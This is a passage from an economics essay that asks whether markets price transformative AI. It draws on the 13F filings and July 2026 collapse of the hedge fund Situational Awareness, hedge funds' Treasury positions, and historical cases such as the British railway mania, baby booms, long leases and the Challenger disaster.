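Contracts on GDP barely exist. Chow and colleagues would like someone to create GDP swaps and GDP-linked bonds, among other instruments. The price of a contract on GDP growth would depend heavily on when it paid. A contract that paid $1 at the end of the first year in which the economy grew by more than 15% would pay people who were only a little richer than before, so its price would be close to the probability, apart from ordinary discounting. A contract that paid $1 in 2046 if a boom had begun by then would look far too cheap, like the two-cent claim in the first section.

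They also mention land. Researchers have estimated the discount rates in rental contracts lasting up to 1,000 years and found them surprisingly low, certainly below 10%. A widespread fear of extinction should raise those rates. But land is hard to short, so its price reflects only the views of buyers and owners, few of whom are likely to have considered AI.

No design solves the problem for extinction. Andrews and Farboodi can ask whether bond investors as a whole have become more or less afraid of it, because a change in that fear would move Treasuries and TIPS in the same proportion. But if a hundred fund managers became certain tomorrow that AI would kill everyone in 2035, and thought that nobody else would believe it in time, most of them would do best to spend their savings, which would hardly affect the bond market.

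## What have hedge funds bet on AI?

Some of the trading by believers in transformative AI is public. The best-documented case is Situational Awareness, a fund that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded in San Francisco in September 2024. He named it after an essay he published that year, which argued that AI would soon need enormous quantities of chips, electricity and data centres. According to its website, the fund expects AI to be the main driver of global market returns over the next decade and looks for companies that AI will help or hurt.

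The hedge fund Situational Awareness began with about $225 million. It managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025 (Garfinkle, 2025, *The AI investing boom gets its posterboy*) and more than $20 billion by June 2026 (Hedgeweek, *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn*).

### What a 13F filing shows

Managers who control at least $100 million of shares traded on American exchanges must publish a list of them every quarter, on a form called 13F. According to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026), the list includes shares, exchange-traded funds, and any put or call options the manager owns (a put gains when the share price falls, a call when it rises). It leaves out short positions, options the manager has sold, shares that trade only abroad, stakes in unlisted companies, Treasury bonds, futures and interest-rate swaps. If a fund bet against long bonds because of AI,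 the bet would therefore not appear on its 13F unless the fund made it by buying an exchange-traded fund or options on one.

The totals are also easy to misread because funds report options on the form at the full value of the underlying shares. A put on a million shares priced at $100 adds $100 million to the total, even if the put cost $5 million, so the total can rise because a fund has become more pessimistic.

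The table gives the figures for Situational Awareness. Most come from Arkolith, HoldingsIntel (*Situational Awareness LP*) and 13Radar, three websites that compile SEC filings. The last row is the sum of the positions listed in Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026).

| End of quarter | Positions | Reported value | Notable holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
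| December 2024 | 6 | $0.25 billion | – |
| March 2025 | 12 | $1.0 billion | – |
| June 2025 | 9 | $2.1 billion | – |
| September 2025 | 28 | $4.1 billion | 46% of the value in options |
| December 2025 | 29 | $5.5 billion | Power companies and bitcoin miners |
| March 2026 | 42 | $13.7 billion | $8.5 billion of puts on chip companies |
| June 2026 | 26 | $20.2 billion | SanDisk and Micron, 56% of the value |
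| September 2026 | 9 | $1.6 billion | SharonAI shares; calls worth two thirds of the total |

The fund bought bitcoin miners because they already had sites and electricity that AI data centres could use. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) describes the other half of the strategy as shorting industries that AI might leave behind.

The total in the March 2026 filing is misleading because it includes puts. Without them, the filing comes to $5.2 billion, slightly less than the whole December filing, although *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) says that Aschenbrenner more than doubled his portfolio in those three months. The puts may have been a bet that chip shares would fall, or insurance for positions that the form doesn't show. By the end of June the fund no longer held them, and it had $11 billion in two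 memory-chip makers.

The June filing was due by 14 August. By then it described a portfolio that the fund no longer owned.

### The collapse in July

Situational Awareness gained 439% in the first half of 2026, partly by borrowing, though reports disagree about how much it borrowed. *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), an article on a German share-tipping site, says the fund held about four dollars of shares for every dollar of capital. It also says the widely quoted peak of $45 billion in assets included loans and private stakes. Another report puts the fund at $24 billion. If that was its capital, $45 billion in assets would be slightly under two dollars for every dollar of capital.

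AI shares fell heavily in July, and the fund lost 67% in the month. With leverage of four to one, a 17% fall in its assets would have caused that loss. At two to one, it would have taken a fall of about 36%, which is believable because some of its largest holdings lost half their value. Asianet Newsable's *SNDK, MU, BE, NBIS Stocks Slip* reports that software companies the fund had shorted, such as Adobe, rose at the same time. The fund had meant its long and short positions to offset each other, but it lost on both.

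On 30 July, Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, bought most of Situational Awareness's $16 billion of listed shares at a discount of at least 10%. The Business Times' *Citadel buys most of hedge fund Situational Awareness’ stock holdings* (2026) reports that this left the fund with about $10 billion, half of it a stake in the AI company Anthropic, which was not yet listed. That stake had not appeared in any 13F. The SEC has since sent subpoenas to Wall Street banks about the fund's trading, according to Fortune (2026).

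IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) gives the fund's returns from its letter to investors. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, because it had gained about 439% before the quarter began. Investors who joined at the end of June lost nearly two thirds of their money. Aschenbrenner wrote that the mistake was borrowing and that he still believed the thesis, though he conceded that being too early is the same as being wrong. The fund has repaid its loans and closed its short positions.

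He has not become less ambitious. In his fund's less constrained scenario, Anthropic's revenue reaches a yearly rate of $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, nearly 4% of American GDP. In the more constrained one, it reaches $420 billion. Analysts expected $130 billion for the whole of 2027. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83 and closed at $91.88 on the 27th, so public investors have not come round to his view.

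Chow and colleagues' argument implies that someone who expects $1.2 trillion should probably also expect higher real interest rates. The nine positions in the September filing include no bond funds or options on them. But the fund's website mentions "prospective macro impacts" among the things it looks at, and it could have sold Treasury futures without outsiders knowing.

### Other funds, and bets against AI

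Many other funds had made similar trades. The Business Times article reports that hedge funds worldwide were heading in July for their largest monthly loss on record, as crowded AI positions lost money. Goldman Sachs told clients that Asian funds that pick shares by studying companies had lost 18.6% on average by 28 July. These losses show that AI positions were large and common, but not how much of a typical fund's capital was in them.

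Morgan Stanley found that when stock-picking funds left their AI positions, they sold shares and bought back short positions in roughly equal amounts. So much of the money had been in bets that some companies would outperform others. A fund that buys $100 of a chipmaker and shorts $100 of a software company can change their relative price, but it doesn't add to total demand for shares.

The best-known investor on the other side is Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis. In November 2026 he disclosed large put positions on Nvidia, Palantir, the Nasdaq 100 index, a fund of semiconductor shares and the insurer MetLife, according to Asianet Newsable's *Situational Awareness Revives AI Portfolio After Summer Collapse*. The puts are a bet that AI shares are too expensive, which could be true whether or not transformative AI is coming.

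NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) reports that all the shares in Situational Awareness's September filing fell between 30 September and mid-November, and that SharonAI, the largest holding, lost 58% in October alone. It attributes the fall partly to worries that AI development would slow down, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had talked of slowing it, and that Democratic gains in Congress might hinder data centres. An owner of data-centre shares can therefore be right about what AI will eventually do and still lose money if governments or laboratories slow its development.

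### Two trillion dollars of Treasuries

Hedge funds' positions in government bonds are far larger than anything they hold in AI companies. In *Decomposing Hedge Funds' U.S. Treasury Exposures* (2026), the Federal Reserve economist Phillip Monin uses large funds' confidential SEC reports to estimate what these positions are for. He finds that in September 2025 the funds had $2.4 trillion of long Treasury positions and $1.6 trillion of short ones. They owned about 8.5% of all privately held Treasuries, up from 4.5% at the start of 2023.

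| Use | Long positions | What makes it pay |
|---|---|---|
| Basis trade | $830 billion | A bond and its futures contract converge in price |
| Maturity-matched trades | $395 billion | Two bonds of similar length converge in price |
| Steepeners | $375 billion | Long yields rise compared with short ones |
| Swap spread trade | $305 billion | Treasury yields fall compared with swap rates |
| Cash reserves | $245 billion | Nothing; the fund keeps them for margin calls and withdrawals |
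| Flatteners | $175 billion | Long yields fall compared with short ones |
| Long-only | $70 billion | Mostly a fall in yields |

In the basis trade, a fund buys a Treasury bond and sells a futures contract that commits it to deliver the same bond later. Suppose the bond costs $100 and the fund will make 10 cents in three months, after paying interest on its borrowing. That profit would hardly justify using $100 of its own money, but the fund can borrow $95 by pledging the bond as security (a repo loan). It then earns 10 cents on $5, or about 8% a year. Don Steinbrugge of the consultancy Agecroft Partners says in *Rekordanteil an US-Staatsanleihen* (2026) that funds often run these trades at 20 times their capital or more.

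If yields then rise by one point, a ten-year bond loses about $8 and the futures contract gains about $8, so the fund still makes 10 cents. Its profit doesn't depend on whether the economy will grow by 2% or 30% a year, so it has no reason to find out. The same is true of the swap spread trade, in which the fund hedges its bonds with a contract that gains when interest rates rise. In the belief-weighted price formula, these funds have a large capacity for bearing risk but use almost none of it to bet on the level of yields.

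Hedge funds can still move yields without meaning to. When President Trump announced tariffs in April 2025, funds closed about $60 billion of swap spread trades in a month and another $40 billion in May. Traders told the Fed that closing these trades had probably worsened the strain in the bond market.

Steepeners are the closest thing in the table to a bet on AI, since a rising chance of transformative AI should lift long yields more than short ones. They would also make money if investors worried about government debt or if the Fed cut short-term rates, which are the more usual reasons for holding them. *Hedge funds sit out Treasury market volatility* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reports that by September 2026 funds were reducing them because the gap between long and short yields had narrowed.

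Monin's categories divide up only the long positions, so a fund that simply shorted Treasuries would not be in the table. But the $1.6 trillion of short positions puts a rough ceiling on such bets. About $830 billion must be the futures side of the basis trade, and the maturity-matched trades need shorts of around $395 billion. That leaves less than $400 billion for steepeners, flatteners and every fund that just expected yields to rise, for whatever reason. (Bets made through swaps are extra, and the reports don't list individual trades, so the ceiling is approximate.)

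Neither these data nor the news coverage of the funds above identifies a hedge fund that has publicly bet on higher long-term rates because of AI. A fund may have made this bet without disclosing it.

### Have believers moved prices?

Hedge funds have probably moved some share prices, at least for a while. The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* (2026) reports that within about a week of Situational Awareness's sale to Citadel, CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, had risen by 47%, SanDisk by 33% and the memory-chip maker SK Hynix by 19%. Prices would rise like this if investors had been marking the shares down because they knew that a large owner had to sell. But Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft confirmed their spending plans in the same week, which would have helped the same companies. Many of these shares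 also fell sharply again in October, when Situational Awareness had no loans left that could force it to sell.

The fund's effect on the share market as a whole must have been small. If shares on American exchanges are worth about $60 trillion, the $20.2 billion the fund reported in June was 0.03% of the total. Even with Gabaix and Koijen's multiplier of five, that much new money would raise the market by less than 0.2%, and the fund's short positions would have offset part of the rise. Other investors who hope for large profits from AI have much more money, but most of them need not expect anything as extreme as 30% growth.

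Hedge funds have almost certainly not bet enough on AI to move bond yields noticeably. Even if all of the remaining $400 billion of short positions were bets on AI, they would have raised the ten-year yield by only 0.05 to 0.08 percentage points, judging by the effect of the Fed's bond purchases. The yield can move by more than that in a day. The funds in the earlier example, with 5% of the market's capacity, had to sell about 15 times as much to move the rate by 0.15 percentage points. American hedge funds as a group have also been buying Treasuries lately, a net $87 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *Hedge funds are piling into the $30 trillion US Treasury market* (2026).

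## How well have markets priced earlier technologies and distant events?

If hedge funds haven't corrected bond yields, prices are only as accurate as the foresight of other investors in bonds and shares. We can judge that foresight by how investors have valued railways and the internet, forecast the effects of ageing and drought, and reacted to the possibility of nuclear war.

### The British railway boom

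Modern passenger railways began in 1830 with the line from Liverpool to Manchester. In the 1840s railway shares rose and fell further than almost anything else on the London market. *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell 2012) builds a weekly share index of the established lines. The index rose by 72% between January 1843 and August 1845, while other companies' shares rose by 16%. By the end of 1850 it was 27% below its January 1843 level. Charlotte Brontë owned railway shares that had first sold for £50 and once reached £120, but were worth £20 in 1849.

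Construction continued after prices began to fall. Parliament authorised 4,538 miles of new line in 1846, and spending peaked the following year at £44 million, nearly as much as the national government's whole budget. That was about 7% of GDP, or three times the share of GDP that the five largest American spenders on AI data centres have forecast spending in 2026.

Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that investors could have foreseen the British railway crash of the 1840s with simple arithmetic. Britain had about 2,400 miles of railway in 1845, which earned £6 million a year. Enthusiasts were planning 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850, and Odlyzko estimates that investors were implicitly counting on annual revenue of £60 million, more than 10% of GDP. That required about ten times as many miles to earn roughly as much per mile. Actual revenue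 in 1852 was £15 million.

Investors also had a way to forecast demand. In the 1830s "traffic takers" had counted existing traffic on roads and canals to predict what a new railway would earn, and their predictions had been good. Odlyzko thinks a careful look at this method would have exposed the flaws in the plans of the 1840s. But investors had also seen a smaller railway boom collapse in the 1830s and many of its lines turn out to be profitable a few years later, so the sceptics seemed to have been wrong.

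Campbell disagrees that the market was irrational. For each of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850, he compared the dividend yields of the established railways with those of 22 other large companies, adjusting for size and risk. Railway shares looked significantly overpriced in 80 of those weeks. When he also adjusted for dividend growth over the next several years, the overpricing disappeared. Investors had paid more for railways whose dividends were about to grow, and had judged this growth well, but they had not foreseen what would happen to dividends after that.

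The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Campbell's regressions cover lines that were already paying dividends, while much of the revenue in Odlyzko's calculation was to come from lines that did not exist yet. They do disagree about whether anyone in 1845 could have predicted the fall in dividends. Campbell lists several causes that investors could not easily have foreseen, including an economic downturn, accounting fraud and the expansion of the network. The expansion is hard to accept as a surprise, because Parliament authorised the lines in public. Between 1847 and 1850 the ten largest railways increased their receipts by 44% and their mileage by 110%, so they earned about a third less per mile.

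Ignorant buyers did not cause the railway boom by themselves. In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner examined investor records and found very few people they could call naive. Railway insiders invested a lot of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors.

The investors were right about the technology. In 1905 British and Irish railways earned £109 million, or 6% of GDP, far more than the £60 million that had seemed absurd. But the growth that investors had expected within six years took about half a century, and most of those who bought near the peak lost money.

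### A boom and crash without mistakes

In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, Pástor and Veronesi (2009) use two effects of uncertainty to explain how shares in a new technology could soar and crash without anyone making a mistake.

If a company's profits are equally likely to grow at 0% or 10% a year for 20 years, they will end up 3.9 times as large on average. If they were certain to grow at 5%, they would end up only 2.7 times as large. Not knowing how good a technology is therefore makes the companies using it more valuable, as long as those companies are a small part of the economy and investors can spread the risk.

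Once the whole economy adopts the technology, investors can no longer spread the risk. If the technology then disappoints, everyone will be poorer at once, and its shares will do badly just when money is most useful, so investors want a lower price to hold them. Good news about the technology raises expected profits, but it also makes widespread adoption more likely, and near the end of the process this added risk can lower share prices by more than the higher profits raise them.

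In Pástor and Veronesi's main example, the economy decides whether to adopt the technology eight years after its invention. Two companies that are expected to earn the same profits then have very different values:

$$\frac{\text{price without adoption}}{\text{price with adoption}}=e^{\gamma A^2s^2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is risk aversion, set at 4. $A$ is about 18 and measures how long the change in productivity has to compound. $s$ is the remaining uncertainty about the yearly gain, about 3.5 percentage points. The ratio comes to nearly five, so adoption would cut the share price by about 80%.

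Investors in the model never expect this fall. They initially give the technology only about a 2% chance of adoption, and they earn a fair return across all the simulated technologies. The crash appears when the technology succeeds, and historians study those cases because the technology succeeded.

The internet boom fits some of the predictions of Pástor and Veronesi's model. The Nasdaq index quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000, then fell back to its 1996 level by October 2002. Its sensitivity to the rest of the market doubled between 1997 and 2002, as the model predicts when a technology's risk spreads through the economy. Productivity growth rose from 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004. Pástor and Veronesi conclude that the economy had adopted the internet by 2002. They find a similar pattern in American railway shares, which fell furthest around 1857, soon after the railways had begun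 to expand west of the Mississippi.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, argue that Pástor and Veronesi's model produces a crash only because it fixes the date of the adoption decision. Just before that date, a little good news can change the expected outcome from no adoption to immediate adoption, so the full discount for risk enters the price at once. If firms can adopt at any time, each piece of good news brings adoption slightly nearer, and the discount enters the price gradually. With the original parameters, the price then rises until adoption. Pástor and Veronesi had tried this version and reported a similar boom and bust, but they plotted the ratio of price to book value. That ratio falls because book value grows, even though the price doesn't fall.

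In Pástor and Veronesi's model, share prices fall while the technology's prospects are still improving. Gutierrez and Ready also found that internet companies' profitability was falling sharply when their shares collapsed, and falling profitability is an ordinary reason for a lower price. One possible reply is that competition can pass the gains from a technology to customers, so profits may fall while productivity rises, as American productivity did after 2002. But the main version of the model treats profitability and productivity as the same thing, so the evidence counts against that version.

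The AI boom did not fit the model either, at least up to December 2025. AI companies' shares and profitability had risen together, although about 70% of firms in one survey were already using AI. This is a rough test, because Gutierrez and Ready admit that nobody can measure the probability of adoption. The model could explain the heavy fall in AI shares in July 2026, after their data end, only if AI's prospects were improving that month.

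After the crash of 2000, the Nasdaq did not regain its March peak until 2015. Hedge funds, as described earlier, had mostly ridden the boom instead of trading against it.

### Babies and droughts

Nobody in 1845 could be sure how much people would use railways, but some changes in demand are much easier to forecast. Children born this year will want bicycles in about six years, beer in about twenty and nursing homes in about eighty. If investors used this information fully, brewers' shares would react to a baby boom within about a year of the births.

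In their 2007 article *Demographics and Industry Returns*, Stefano DellaVigna and Joshua Pollet tested whether share prices reflect predictable changes in demand. They combined data on what people buy at each age with population forecasts to predict demand in dozens of American industries. Predicted demand growth over the next five years did not help to forecast share returns, so prices already included it. Predicted growth five to ten years ahead did help, and one extra percentage point of yearly demand growth in that period was associated with returns 5 to 10 percentage points higher in the current year.

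The size is plausible, since an extra percentage point of annual growth for five years raises sales by about 5%, and profits usually rise by more than sales because some costs are fixed. Investors seem to have noticed the change only when it was within about five years, and then to have priced it in fully.

A strategy based on these forecasts earned about 6% a year after adjusting for risk. This suggests that the forecasts were valuable, though populations change slowly, so a few decades of data contain only a few independent baby booms and busts. Company managers also seem to have noticed the mispricing. In a later article, DellaVigna and Pollet found that industries issued more shares when demand was about to grow and fewer when the growth was further away, which makes sense if managers thought their shares were still undervalued.

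Harrison Hong, Frank Weikai Li and Jiangmin Xu found a similar delay with drought in *Climate Risks and Market Efficiency* (2019). Each year they ranked 31 countries by their long-run trend in drought, using a standard index of soil moisture. Food companies in the countries with the worst trends later had weaker profit growth and lower share returns.

The lower returns suggest that investors underestimated the risk. If they had understood it, they would have paid less for those shares from the start and then earned a normal return, or a higher one as compensation for the risk. The evidence is thinner than DellaVigna and Pollet's, since it covers one industry and drought trends might coincide with other problems in the same countries. Still, anyone could have calculated the trends from published weather data.

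### Leases that last a century

Some investors attach value to the very distant future. In England and Wales, and in Singapore, a buyer can own a home outright (a freehold) or for a fixed period such as 99 or 999 years (a leasehold). The difference in price between a 100-year lease and a freehold is what buyers will pay now to own the home from 2126 onwards.

Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel compared the prices of otherwise similar homes in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (2015). A 100-year lease sold for at least 10% less than a freehold. If rents grow at a steady rate $g$ and buyers discount them at $r$, the discount on a lease of $T$ years is

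$$e^{-(r-g)T}$$

and a 10% discount at 100 years implies that $r-g$ is about 2.3% a year. Buyers who discounted at 6% more than the growth of rents would pay only 0.2% extra for a freehold.

This looks like much better foresight than the stock market showed about beer. But freehold buyers don't have to forecast any change, only believe that people will keep wanting homes. English prices are also a little hard to interpret, because since 1993 most owners of long leases on flats have had a legal right to buy an extension, which Singapore's leaseholders don't have.

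Chow and colleagues suggested that land and leases might reveal fears of extinction. With log utility, $r-g$ equals impatience plus the yearly chance of extinction, whatever the growth rate. If $r-g$ is 2.3% and impatience is 1%, that leaves up to 1.3% a year for extinction, or up to 73% over a century, so the lease discount can hardly rule out serious worry. The danger might also be temporary. Suppose the same buyers came to expect an even chance of extinction ten years from now and no danger after that. Freehold and lease prices would both fall by about 40%, but the lease discount would only shrink from 10% to 8.3%. That change would be hard to notice, while the fall in house prices would be obvious.

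### Nuclear war and a pandemic

On the evening of 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. The S&P 500 fell by a little under 3% the next day and recovered the loss the day after. Kennedy later put the chance of war between one in three and even.

A small fall in share prices is poor evidence about the chance of total destruction, because selling shares, like any bet on extinction, makes sense only if the seller can spend the money first. The small fall therefore does not show that investors were much calmer than the president.

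Comparing companies gets around part of this problem. Chow and colleagues mention a study in which companies headquartered in the cities most likely to be targets did worse than others during the crisis. That is a sensible reaction to a limited war, since some cities would survive and shares in companies there would still be worth owning. The result shows that investors were thinking about the missiles, but it is weak evidence of how likely they thought it was that nobody would survive.

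The COVID-19 pandemic is a better test of how quickly markets react, because almost everyone expected to survive it. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020. The S&P 500 still reached a record on 19 February, then fell by 34% in under five weeks.

In *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19* (2020), Stefano Ramelli and Alexander Wagner found that shares of American companies with more exposure to China were already doing worse than others in January and February. When the virus spread to Europe and the United States, shares of companies with a lot of debt and little cash fell most. So investors reacted to the disruption of Chinese factories weeks before they reacted to the threat to companies everywhere.

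If investors had seen a one-in-five chance of the 34% fall that followed, the S&P 500 should have been about 7% lower on 19 February 2020. It was instead at a record high, which suggests that they thought the chance was much smaller, even though COVID-19 was spreading easily and was front-page news. This may be because earlier outbreaks such as SARS had stayed mostly in Asia. But the February price was not clearly a mistake, because the index was back at a record by August, helped by enormous government support. Judged by the August price, the index was further from its value in March than in February.

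### Lithium and the space shuttle

Chow and colleagues give two examples of markets that were "eerily good at forecasting hard-to-anticipate events". In both, investors seem to have worked out a secret or an unknown cause from very little information.

In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian used share prices to identify the metal used as fuel in the hydrogen bomb. He worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute for the American military. He looked at the share prices of companies that produced the likely metals and correctly picked lithium, but RAND suppressed his paper.

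Chow and colleagues say that lithium producers' shares jumped by 461% after the announcement of the first hydrogen bomb tests. According to Joseph Newhard's *The stock market speaks* (2014), which repeated Alchian's exercise, that was the return on one company, Lithium Corporation of America, over the whole of 1954. Its shares rose by 48% in the three weeks after the test of 1 March and finished the month up 28%. That test was not the first, since the United States had exploded a hydrogen device in 1952. A gain of 28% in a month is still striking. But the company's employees and suppliers would have known if the government was ordering more lithium, and a few of them could have moved the price by buying shares, without anyone deducing anything about bombs.

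The *Challenger* example is better supported. The space shuttle broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, and a presidential commission took until June to report that a seal in a booster rocket had failed. In *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (2003), Michael Maloney and Harold Mulherin found that shares in Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, fell about 12% on the day of the accident, while shares in the other three main contractors fell about 3% or less. They found no sign that insiders had made large profits, and they could not explain how the information had reached the price.

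A random guess would have picked the right contractor one time in four, and people retell the story because the market got it right. The episode is still good evidence that markets can combine scattered clues very quickly. But investors didn't forecast anything in either case, because the bomb already contained lithium and the seal had already failed. Some people knew or suspected the truth, and others could expect it to come out within months.

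### How far ahead do investors look?

| Case | How far ahead | What investors had to judge | What prices did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Challenger* | Already happened | Which company was at fault | Right within a day |
| Lithium | Already happened | Which metal the bomb used | Right within weeks |
| COVID-19 | Weeks | Whether an outbreak would spread | About a month late |
| Established railways | A few years | Growth in dividends | About right |
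| New railways | 5 to 7 years | Revenue of a much larger network | Far too optimistic |
| Baby booms | 5 to 10 years | Demand for particular goods | Ignored it |
| Drought | Decades | Profits of food companies | Reacted too slowly |
| Leases | A century or more | That people will still want homes | Gave it substantial value |

These results depend on whether something will change as well as how far away it is. Investors price things well if they are about to be revealed or will stay the same. They do badly at pricing changes more than about five years away, even changes as predictable as children growing up.

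Transformative AI would be a change that most forecasts put more than five years away. Suppose bond investors also ignored everything beyond five years. With a rate of 1.65% without AI and no term premium, as in the earlier calculations, the ten-year real yield of 2.78% would then allow for about a 12% chance of arrival in the next five years. The yield would be the same whether the chance of arrival in the 2030s was 5% or 80%. Yields would still be good evidence against a boom in 2028 but poor evidence against one in 2035. That is a weaker conclusion than that of Chow and colleagues, who reject arrival within the next ten years.

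Bond investors may look further ahead than shareholders do, since many of them buy 30-year bonds. Chow and colleagues found a link between inflation-linked yields and later growth, which would be surprising if no investors looked more than five years ahead. But growth changed slowly, so investors who just assumed that recent growth would continue would have produced much the same pattern. The data contain no sudden acceleration, so they can't show whether bond yields would have predicted one.

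Investors might be more likely to neglect transformative AI because it has no precedent. But neglect is partly a lack of attention, and people discuss AI more now than they discussed the future demand for beer in the 1990s. When investors paid attention to a new technology in 1845 and 1999, they expected its profits too soon. The record therefore gives little reason to expect bond yields to adjust smoothly as transformative AI approaches. Yields could stay low while it seems distant, then rise too far within a few months, possibly because of a false alarm.
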